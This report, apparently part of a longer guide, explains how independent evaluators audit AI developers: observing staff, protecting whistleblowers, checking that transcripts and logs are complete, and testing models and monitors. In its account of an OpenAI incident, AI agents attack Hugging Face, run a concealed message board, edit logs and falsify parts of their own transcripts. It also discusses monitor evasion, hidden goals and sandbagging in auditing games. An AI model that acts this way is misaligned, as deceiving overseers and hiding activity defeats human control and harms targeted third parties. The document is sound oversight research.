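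Staff may also get used to an observer, and the review lists this habituation among the ways to reduce the effect, along with shorter observation periods. After three months, an alert team has probably grown used to an embedded evaluator sitting nearby. Even if staff never relax completely, the company handles alerts better for as long as the evaluator stays, though perhaps only in the rooms where the evaluator sits.

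### How airlines observe normal flights

Airlines have reduced crews' incentive to perform for an observer by promising that the observations won't get anyone into trouble. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits in a spare cockpit seat on ordinary scheduled flights. The observer records the difficulties the crew faces, such as bad weather or a confusing instruction from air traffic control, as well as the crew's mistakes and how they handle both. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation agency, published a manual for it in 2002.

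The method depends on a set of rules that management and pilots accept before the first flight:

- The crew may refuse to carry the observer.
- The observer writes down nothing that would identify the crew.
- The airline may not use the observations to discipline anyone.
- The notes go to a place that the pilots trust, often an outside organisation.
- Representatives of the airline and its pilots go through the data together and remove entries that misread the airline's procedures.
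- Management receives patterns across many flights, and pilots also get to see the results.

Airlines also carry out formal "line checks", in which an examiner rides on a normal flight and grades the pilots. A pilot who does badly may have to retrain before flying again, so pilots have a strong reason to follow procedures closely that day, and most pass. Safety audit observers, by contrast, record at least one crew error on most flights. The errors are usually small, and many have no consequences. A pilot may set the wrong altitude and correct it seconds later, or run through a checklist from memory.

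Both results can be true, because a line check shows that pilots can follow the procedures, while the audit gives a better idea of how often they do. If crews on a third of flights skip the same checklist item, the airline may conclude that the checklist comes at a bad moment and move it. The audit's figures are probably still too favourable, because the observer sits just behind the pilots.

An AI developer could use much the same rules for its alert team. Observers would sit in on ordinary shifts, take no names and count how often people closed an alert without reading it. But an airline has hundreds or thousands of pilots, while a developer's alert team might have five people, so everyone at the company would know whom the report was about. The promise not to punish them would therefore matter more than leaving out their names.

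The airline's audit also exists mainly to help the airline, whereas an evaluator of an AI developer may publish what it finds. The promise should therefore protect individual employees without shielding the company from criticism. It should cover someone who skips a step because the queue is too long, but make an exception for serious misconduct, such as falsifying the record afterwards.

### Inspectors who stay for years

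Inspectors who stay for years learn what is normal at a site, but they risk "capture", which means coming to share the outlook of the company they inspect. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants and examiners who work inside large banks have shown both the benefits and the limits of long familiarity.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressurised water. The corrosion had gone on for years while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors on site. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office concluded that the commission's inspections and its assessments of the plant's operator had given the commission inaccurate and incomplete information. The commission's staff had regarded the operator as a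 good performer, which made them less likely to question it.

Evaluators can become lax without anyone being corrupt. Trusting a company that has done well for years is usually justified, and it saves time. An evaluator who has found Anthropic's engineers honest on 20 occasions will probably check their 21st answer less carefully.

Problems inside the regulator have sometimes weakened bank supervision. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its examiners had not seen the crisis coming. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and hesitated to challenge their own superiors. Three years later, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had placed at Goldman Sachs. She said she was fired for refusing to change a critical finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy.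 The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

An evaluation organisation could make the same mistake by leaving an embedded team's findings to a manager whose job includes keeping the developer happy. The team should be able to take a disputed finding to someone without that responsibility.

AI evaluators currently visit developers for a few days or weeks, so they probably learn too little about them. Longer stays would help if evaluators guard against capture from the start. One inexpensive safeguard is to bring in a newcomer for a week every few months and ask for a list of everything that seems strange. The resident team will be able to explain most of the items, but any that it had noticed and stopped questioning deserve another look.

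### Asking staff and checking their answers

Employees can tell evaluators where to look. For example, a member of Anthropic's staff initiated the March test of the company's monitoring, separately from the risk assessment that METR was carrying out at four companies. Von Arx told NPR that staff "help you find your blind spots".

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR combined its own tests with information from the companies about what their models could do, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast they were progressing. It sorted the evidence by whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. METR could study means and motive by testing the models. Opportunity depends on the safeguards inside each company, so METR had to rely more on what the companies told it. At Anthropic, the March test also let METR check part of the company's account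 against the live system.

Questionnaires and interviews can both supply this kind of information. Evaluators can send every company the same questionnaire, which makes the answers easier to compare. The company then has time to find the right figures, but its lawyers can also adjust the wording. Interviewers get less polished answers and can follow up on surprises, but they may each ask the same question differently.

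Answers about particular events are the easiest to check. Suppose a developer writes in a questionnaire that staff review every serious alert within 24 hours. The evaluator can ask an engineer to describe the last serious alert they handled, and then look it up in the log. If that alert waited 70 hours, there may be a good explanation, so the evaluator checks another 30 serious alerts at random. If 12 of those also took more than a day, the questionnaire answer described the company's policy rather than what staff actually do.

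Neither the engineer in this example nor the person who filled in the questionnaire has necessarily lied. People often describe the rule when someone asks what they do. They also forget dates and repeat stories they heard from colleagues, so three people who tell the same story may have a single source. It helps to ask each of them how they know.

Some events leave no record, such as a manager telling an employee in a corridor to drop a concern. The evaluator can still ask what happened next. If the employee had planned an experiment and cancelled it that afternoon, the cancelled booking for computing time would support the employee's account without proving it. If nothing supports or contradicts the account, the evaluator should treat it as one person's account and keep looking.

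### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees will tell evaluators much less if they think they could lose their jobs for it. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on its response to the attack.

The Wall Street Journal traces the dismissals to an article of 1 September in The Information, a technology news site, which claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called them to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed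 them.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

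All three say that they never shared confidential information outside the company, but their accounts of the dismissals differ:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and never explained what he had done wrong. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He also suspected that the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
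- Balesni says that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible with Greenblatt, but says that he had permission to talk to him and had removed company secrets.
- Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company had no problem with the access itself.

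CNBC (2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni both believe the cause was how they communicated with evaluators. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what is public. OpenAI has not said what information it thinks the three mishandled, possibly for legal reasons. Disappearing messages would worry any company looking for a leak, because they destroy evidence of whether someone leaked. Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies that he leaked confidential information to The Information.

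Whichever account is true, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Wang feared that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening. Both have an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But the fear is plausible when colleagues know that someone lost his job after talking to evaluators and don't know which rule he broke.

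On 8 October, the three researchers wrote a letter asking OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* discusses the letter. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with its recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would say this whether or not it meant it, so employees would need to see more than a statement.

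In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to dismiss them. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly.

### Who may talk to the evaluators

Under OpenAI's agreements of 16 November, evaluators from Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees on a list that OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that Transluce also needs approval for the researchers it talks to.

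A list tells the employees on it that they are allowed to talk, which Korbak apparently could not take for granted even though it was his job to talk. It also helps the company keep track of who may have revealed a secret. But it lets the company leave out the people most likely to criticise it, and an employee who isn't on the list can't approach the evaluators in confidence.

The combined effect of fear and a restricted list can be large. Suppose that 12 employees know about a serious fault, and each has a 15% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator if free to do so:

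| | No fear of punishment | Fear halves each person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator can speak to all 12 | 86% | 61% |
| Evaluator can speak to 3 of the 12 | 39% | 21% |

The percentages are the chances that at least one person mentions the fault, assuming that each decides independently. But colleagues talk, so one dismissal may silence all 12. The company could also leave all 12 off the list, making the chance zero.

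### Protections for staff

The most basic protection is a written rule, given to every employee, on what they may tell evaluators and how. Anthropic has made a start by telling staff that they should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. This makes sharing the default, so employees need a reason to withhold information.

Staff also need a private way to reach evaluators. The company can reasonably insist on an approved messaging system that keeps records, as long as managers can't read the messages whenever they like. An outside lawyer could hold the decryption key and release messages only for a specific leak investigation. This would protect the company better than having staff use disappearing messages on personal phones, and staff wouldn't have to guess whether the security team might demand to see those phones.

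The company will sometimes need to discipline someone who has spoken to evaluators, perhaps for a reason unrelated to the evaluators. It could agree to give that person the reason in writing and to have a board member with no role in the decision review the evidence first. Because the board has power over management, this would give someone with authority a chance to notice if the reason was a pretext. If the employee had leaked secrets, the review would delay discipline by a few days, and the company could suspend the employee's access in the meantime.

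California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells METR first may not have the same protection. Until the law changes, the contract between developer and evaluator could forbid retaliation and set a penalty large enough to deter it.

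A survey can protect people who won't risk an interview. With "randomised response", a method used in surveys since the 1960s, the evaluator might ask 200 employees whether a manager has ever discouraged them from raising a safety concern. Each employee secretly tosses a coin, then answers truthfully if it lands heads and says "yes" regardless if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore reveals little about any one person. If 60% say yes, the evaluator subtracts the 50% expected to have got tails and doubles the remaining 10% to get an estimate of 20%.

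This privacy makes the results less precise. With 200 answers, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The method would be nearly useless for a team of five but could work across a whole research department.

### Reasonable limits on what staff can say

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from evaluators, but they can usually protect it without preventing staff from describing a safety problem:

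| Information | Reasonable limit | What staff should still be free to say |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | Staff don't explain how the design works | Whether the design makes the model harder to monitor |
| Customers' data | Staff don't share names or contents | That an agent misused customers' data, and when |
| Legal advice | Staff don't repeat what lawyers told them | The facts of the incident that the lawyers discussed |
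| Security weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed | Staff tell only evaluators cleared to hear the details | That a weakness exists and how long the company has known |

The limit on architecture is the hardest to apply because the design may be the danger. Balesni and Korbak worried about designs that would let models reason without writing their thoughts down. An employee who could say only that a new model was "harder to monitor" would give METR a reason to investigate, but not enough detail to judge how serious the problem was. The developer could let one or two evaluators learn the design under stricter secrecy, perhaps with a ban on working for competitors for a year or two afterwards. If the developer refuses, the evaluators can still test how much of the model's reasoning they can read.

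Evaluators also have duties to staff. Before an interview, they should explain what they can keep confidential, because a court may order them to hand over their notes and anonymity is difficult in a small team. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research generally can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. A request for confirmation that is too specific could reveal who spoke. If an employee met alone with a manager, asking OpenAI to confirm what the manager said would identify the employee. The evaluator would do better to ask for the records of every such meeting that month and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the employee.

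## Checking that the records are complete

An evaluator who asks for every record of a certain kind needs a way to tell whether the company has supplied them all. Auditors check whether each record in a set is true and whether any are missing.

Checking that records are accurate is easier than checking that they are complete, because the evaluator has specific claims to check. If a transcript records that an AI agent deleted a file at noon, the evaluator can check whether the file is gone. But an evaluator who has 300 accurate transcripts can't tell from them that there was a 301st.

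An evaluator can check whether a record is true by starting from the record and looking for the event it describes. To check that the records are complete, the evaluator has to learn of an event from another source and then look for its record.

### Who should draw the sample

Suppose a developer runs a safety test ten times on a model that fails it 20% of the time. If the evaluator draws three of the runs at random, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three are passes. If the developer picks the three, it can show all passes as long as at least three of the ten runs passed, which happens more than 99.9% of the time.

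Hand-picked passes are almost as easy to find for a much worse model:

| How often the model fails | Three random runs all pass | The company can find three passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 94.5% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 32% |

The selection may be innocent, since engineers often suspect that a failed run came from a broken test and leave it out.

The evaluator should also define the full set from which the sample comes. Defining it as "all completed runs" excludes any run that an engineer stopped because the agent was misbehaving. A better definition would be every run that started between two dates, including those that crashed or that somebody stopped.

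The developer should first number the runs and give the evaluator a hash of the list, so that nobody can change the list unnoticed. The evaluator should choose the random numbers only after receiving the hash. A developer that knew the numbers beforehand could put harmless runs in those positions.

### What 300 transcripts can miss

If 1% of transcripts show a problem, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of including none of them. A clean sample of 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* transcripts is clean, the true rate is unlikely to be above 3/*n*.

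This assumes that the evaluator recognises every instance of the problem in the sample. If the evaluator notices only 70% of them, the chance of missing the problem rises from 5% to about 12%. At OpenAI, the AI classifiers that searched for falsified transcripts did not flag the agent that had started the message board, although it had falsified part of its own transcript.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator draws the transcripts one at a time from the whole set. Picking ten days at random and reading 30 transcripts from each is often more convenient, but it is less reliable when problems cluster. They tend to cluster because agents with the same faulty task are likely to misbehave together. If all the bad transcripts come from 1% of days, and every transcript from those days is bad, a sample of ten days misses them about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Drawing the 300 transcripts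 individually from all the days brings the chance of missing them back to 5%.

Random sampling works badly for very rare events. If one transcript in 10,000 shows an agent breaking into another company, a random sample of 300 will contain no such transcript 97% of the time. The evaluator would need to sample about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

For rare events, it is better to search where they are most likely, such as among agents with unusually wide permissions or runs that lasted much longer than expected. This search can find a serious incident but can't show how common such incidents are, so the evaluator still needs a random sample and should report the two sets of results separately.

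### The missing money at Wirecard

Good sampling doesn't help if the audited company controls where the evidence comes from. According to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, the German payments company Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing. Wirecard had claimed to hold the money in escrow accounts managed by a trustee. The sum was about a quarter of the company's balance sheet total, according to the South China Morning Post's *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing*.

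Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. From 2016 to 2018, EY did not ask OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money, to confirm the balances. It relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, according to people cited in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*.

Fortune (2020) reports that OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. If EY had written to the bank and received a reply directly from it, the auditors would probably have learned this years earlier.

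EY came close to uncovering Wirecard's fraud in 2016, when it questioned a reply from the trustee, Citadelle, concerning €150 million. Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that the reply covered a different kind of cash and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle sent one the same day, but to Wirecard, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager on trial in Munich, told the court that he had forged Citadelle's confirmations himself in later years.

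In 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another firm, KPMG (2020), to investigate allegations in the press. For about €1 billion of payments into the trust accounts, KPMG received the trustee's confirmations but no bank statements, and it concluded that it could not say whether the revenue behind the payments existed. Six days after the date of KPMG's report, Wirecard cited the confirmations from its partners and trustees in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) and claimed that auditors had verified the same revenue.

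In March 2020, two banks apparently confirmed to EY that they held money for Wirecard. KPMG would not rely on these confirmations until it heard directly from the neutral department at each bank that normally answers such requests. That June, EY identified "spurious balance confirmations" for the €1.9 billion, according to DW's *Wirecard shares plunge as €1.9 billion goes missing*.

EY said that the fraud involved many parties around the world and that even very robust procedures might not have uncovered it. This is a reasonable defence where outsiders helped to forge the evidence, but a weak one for not asking OCBC. Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the audits of 2016 to 2018. It fined the audit firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years. The decision was still open to appeal.

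AI evaluators are often in EY's position, since most of their evidence passes through the developer. Sometimes another organisation has its own records to compare with the developer's. For example, OpenAI said that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the agents' access that day, and the transcripts were consistent with this.

### The transcripts OpenAI supplied

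The transcripts came only from OpenAI, so Greenblatt and his co-investigators had to work out how many were missing. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for more so they could form their own picture of the incident. OpenAI added about 200 selected transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million message board entries.

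OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This was a sensible way to trace the attack, but the investigators couldn't tell what the search had left out. On 3 August, they proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to continue with what they had as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

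The investigators used the message board to measure the gaps in the transcripts. An agent had written each message, so a complete set of transcripts would show every message being written. During the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack. They could trace only three of the 15 to a transcript, and OpenAI later traced another three.

Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. The true share was probably a little higher, because the search sometimes missed a match. By the time OpenAI shared this result on 12 August, it had collected a fuller set of transcripts.

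For the third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had selected every transcript from the benchmark between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's location, a simple rule that the investigators could check. They drew another 100 messages and found the exact moment of writing for 93. For six more, they found the agent that was probably responsible.

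This is strong evidence that little was missing, although with one untraced message in a sample of 100, the true share of traceable messages could still be about 95%. The test also measures the share of messages, not agents. An agent that posted 500 messages was 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that posted one message, and an agent that only read the board could not appear at all.

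The board's records could also have had gaps. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access that might have let them delete messages. The investigators thought deletion unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI also gave an attestation, a formal statement by the company, that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that it had. An attestation doesn't prove that records are complete, but it makes matters more serious for the company if someone later discovers that records are missing. Evaluators also learn something when a company refuses to give one. Wirecard's management, for example, never gave KPMG the final signed statement that KPMG had requested.

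### Other ways to find a gap

The investigators were lucky that the agents had left a second record of their activity. In an ordinary audit, the evaluator may have to look for one.

Computing records are a good place to start, because every agent uses computing power and developers usually meter it. Suppose the meters show that agents wrote 8 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in July, but July's transcripts contain only 7.2 billion, so 10% of the tokens are missing. Some runs may have crashed before they saved anything, so the evaluator should ask for a list of the runs without transcripts and investigate a random sample. The comparison should include only the tokens that agents wrote, because agents reread their earlier text many times and the meter may count it each time.

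Monthly totals reveal large gaps much better than small ones. A missing transcript of 2 million tokens would be 0.025% of July's activity, so nobody would notice it without comparing the records run by run.

If the developer rents its computers, the cloud provider can send the billing records directly to the evaluator, much as OCBC could have written to EY. A developer with its own data centres controls both sets of records. It would still have to alter both sets consistently to hide a run, which is harder if separate teams keep them.

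Evaluators can also ask for logs that nobody can edit without leaving a trace. In one common design, each entry has a time stamp and a hash calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes or deletes an old entry, the hashes after it no longer match. The developer could hide the change by recalculating those hashes, so it needs to send the latest hash to the evaluator regularly, perhaps every hour. It could then rewrite at most the last hour's entries without detection.

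The agents should have no control over these logs. During the Hugging Face attack, agents often edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts, because OpenAI had recorded them by a different mechanism. Some agents also planted false commands in their transcripts. A secure log would still have preserved those commands, because it protects entries only after they are written.

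The evaluator also needs to check that the developer's register of evaluations is complete. Wirecard gave KPMG a list of its management board's resolutions, then supplied a resolution that wasn't on it. KPMG concluded that it couldn't tell whether the list was complete. An evaluator could look for such gaps deliberately by collecting mentions of evaluations from emails and interviews and looking each one up in the register. If the register contains 17 of 20 evaluations found this way, it may be missing about 15% of all evaluations, or more if people tend not to mention the ones that went badly.

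The developer can make omissions easier to detect by numbering each evaluation before it starts, so that a deleted entry leaves a gap in the sequence. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. Evaluators could check such a log for gaps in the same way.

A surprise request for data tests completeness best if it names particular records. If the evaluator picks 50 runs from the computing records and asks for their transcripts, the developer doesn't choose the sample, and a short deadline leaves it little time to decide which transcripts to withhold. Wirecard took several months to supply some of the documents KPMG had requested and never supplied others.

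Evaluators shouldn't leave missing records out of the calculation. If they receive 46 of the 50 sampled transcripts and find no problems in those 46, the share of the sample with problems is between 0% and 8%, depending on the other four. The evaluator should report that range and the developer's explanation for the gap.

Records from a third party also help evaluators check whether a company's records are complete. Wirecard told KPMG that no formal minutes existed for certain quarterly meetings in 2016 and 2017, but EY then provided some. Either Wirecard had been wrong about its own records or the minutes might not have been genuine.

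### Activity that nobody logged

None of these methods can recover a record that was never made. Wirecard said that its management board took no minutes at its meetings, so KPMG could request individual resolutions but could not read the discussions that led to them.

An AI developer's records may have similar gaps, for example if engineers settle a safety question over lunch or start an agent with logging switched off. The agent will still use computing power and may leave traces in other systems it contacts, but the lunch conversation will probably leave nothing except people's memories.

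Recording can also fail by accident. Many of the OpenAI transcripts were missing short stretches because the agent's container, the isolated software environment it worked in, had reset to an earlier state. One agent saw messages on the board that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. The investigators estimated that resets had erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts stopped too early, and in one case a message appeared about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended.

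Evaluators can sometimes reconstruct missing information. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators found moments when an agent had checked the clock, then estimated the times in between. When they tested the method on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off.

When evaluators can't reconstruct what the agents did, they can still report what the logs don't cover. A developer that can't say what its agents did on a particular afternoon has a serious weakness in its controls, even if nothing went wrong.

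### Privacy and volume

Some records exist, but evaluators can't read them. Transcripts may contain customers' private messages or employees' personal details. Goyal and colleagues list privacy and trade secrets among the reasons companies resist giving auditors access.

The evaluator can ask for a full list of transcripts with only harmless details, such as the date, length and model. The evaluator can then count the transcripts and draw the sample before anyone removes private material. If the company withholds 40% of the sample because it contains customers' data, the findings apply only to the other 60%. Problems may well be more common in the part the evaluator couldn't see.

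An employee can sometimes help investigators check the excluded material. The part of OpenAI's system that contained the message board held about 20 million entries, but the investigators received only the 1.2 million that began with "zz", the prefix agents used for their messages. They worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the other 18.8 million and confirmed that they did not look like deliberate communication. This was less independent than searching the entries on their own, but much better than assuming that every message began with the prefix.

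The volume of records can limit an investigation as strictly as privacy does. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 250 hours to read one of 5 million tokens, so the investigators had to rely on AI to read them.

Even then, the time needed to search the transcripts depended heavily on how fast OpenAI let the team use its models. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, reading all 1,300 once would have taken 2.7 hours at the original limit of 40 million tokens a minute. The team's twelve searches of the full set would have taken more than 32 hours, most of a two-day visit. By the third visit, OpenAI had raised the limit to 400 million tokens a minute, which would cut the total to just over three hours.

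## Testing models and safeguards independently

Records cover only what has already happened. To learn what a model or safeguard would do in a new situation, an evaluator has to create that situation and observe the result.

Suppose a developer says its monitoring software catches 80% of harmful actions by AI agents. An evaluator tries 100 harmful actions that the developer has never seen, and the software catches 60. Allowing for chance, it probably catches between 50% and 69% of actions like these. The developer may have measured its 80% honestly, using actions its own engineers had thought of, but the figure doesn't hold for the actions the evaluator tried.

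Anthropic has reported a similar limit in its own software. According to *Embedded Assessments*, by Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors for cheating during training reliably detected around 90% of the cheats in a test that used only cheats the company already knew about. Anthropic also concluded that the monitors would not withstand an attacker who kept revising a cheat until it got through, though it considers that much persistence unrealistic. An outside evaluator can test the monitors by playing the role of that attacker.

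Breaking a safeguard is stronger evidence than failing to break it. One escape from a sandbox proves that escape is possible, while 50 failed attempts may only mean that the evaluator lacked skill or time. How much the failures show depends largely on the evaluator's access.

### What each level of access reveals

An evaluator with no special access can test only the product that everyone else uses. In *Expanding External Access*, Charnock and colleagues point out that the product's filters can hide what the underlying model is capable of, and that limits on the number of queries may leave too few results for reliable statistics. Deeper access removes some of these obstacles:

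| Access | What the evaluator can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | See what ordinary users get | What the model can do without its filters, and any danger before release |
| Black-box, before release | Look for dangerous abilities and for ways past the safeguards | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Grey-box | Get more precise results from the same number of queries | Most of the model's internal workings |
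| White-box | Search internal signals for signs of deception, and train the model further to see whether it improves | What the signals mean, which is often unclear |

Black-box access can vary widely. Some evaluators get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, so they can measure its abilities directly. Some also get its chain of thought. If a model gives a wrong answer about a virus, its chain of thought may show that it reached the right answer but withheld it.

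Grey-box access includes the probabilities of a model's possible answers, so an evaluator can find out how often the model would choose answer B with a single query instead of asking the same question 100 times and counting. But outsiders can also use these probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design, so developers have a reason to withhold them.

Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators more access when the stakes are higher. Black-box access with little background information might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. They recommend grey-box access and substantial information for a release with much greater capabilities, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. They believe these levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice, which doesn't define the standards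 in detail.

Intuitively, more access should lead to better findings. Researchers have begun to test this by planting faults in models and asking others to find them.

### Searching for a hidden goal

In an auditing game, one team deliberately gives a model a fault, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first team knows the fault, the game can measure how well the search worked. A real audit can't measure this, since nobody knows how many faults the evaluators missed.

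In 2025, a group led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then challenged teams of researchers to identify it. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data succeeded, while a team limited to an API did not.

This is evidence that deeper access helps, but a game with only a few teams can't separate the effect of access from the teams' skill. It also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more. The teams couldn't replay the game to settle these questions because they already knew its answer.

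AI agents can repeat an auditing game because each new copy starts with no memory of earlier attempts. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that chatted with the model, searched its training data and examined its internal workings, and found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The agent often stuck to an early theory, so Anthropic ran many copies at once and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

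If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, four independent attempts have a 43% chance of at least one success. Many agents together therefore did only about as well as four independent ones, either because they tended to make the same mistakes or because the correct theory was hard to tell from the wrong ones. Hiring a second evaluator with different methods may help more than running the first evaluator's agents again.

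Tools for reading the model's internal signals and for searching its training data were key to winning, which fits the result with human teams. But Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated the agent's score. The agent also sometimes failed in ways that a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

### When deeper access did not help

A larger set of games had a different result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

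| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Chat and the least successful white-box tool | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools were all black-box. In each, a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts, so the agent saw how the target behaved in many more situations than it would have thought of alone. Without the second model's prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

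White-box tools raised success from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it and had received the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. When those models had also received the stronger training against confessing, even the best black-box tools lost most of their advantage.

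The agent often failed to benefit from useful evidence that was available to it. In some cases it rarely used the tool, and in others it couldn't distinguish a real signal from noise or didn't form a theory from the evidence. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a human expert or a stronger agent might have done better with the same tools. It also couldn't search the training data, which had been very valuable in Anthropic's earlier game.

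For an evaluator negotiating access, training data may be as useful as a view of the model's internal workings, and the contract should leave enough time for people who know how to use either. The success rates overstate how well an evaluator would do in practice, because an evaluator can't publish ten accusations against a developer in the hope that one is true.

### Mistaking honest models for deceptive ones

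Every model in these two games had a fault, so the agents could not wrongly flag a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made that mistake possible. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on a test than they could. The other three did their best but had distracting behaviors, such as switching languages.

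The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal signals. It classified one of the five models correctly, catching one of the two sandbaggers but missing the other and wrongly flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes improved the honest models too. A higher score after training therefore did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

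A safety evaluator may not need to determine whether a model has been hiding its abilities. Training on one correct answer restored both sandbagging models to their full ability, so an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can report its score after training. To make this possible, the developer needs to let the evaluator train a copy of the model, or do the training itself under the evaluator's supervision.

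The models in this game were probably harder to catch than a model that learned to sandbag by accident, because the first team had trained them to defeat the second. That makes them a reasonable stand-in for models from a dishonest developer. But the game involved only one team of searchers and a handful of models, too few to establish how often such searches fail in general.

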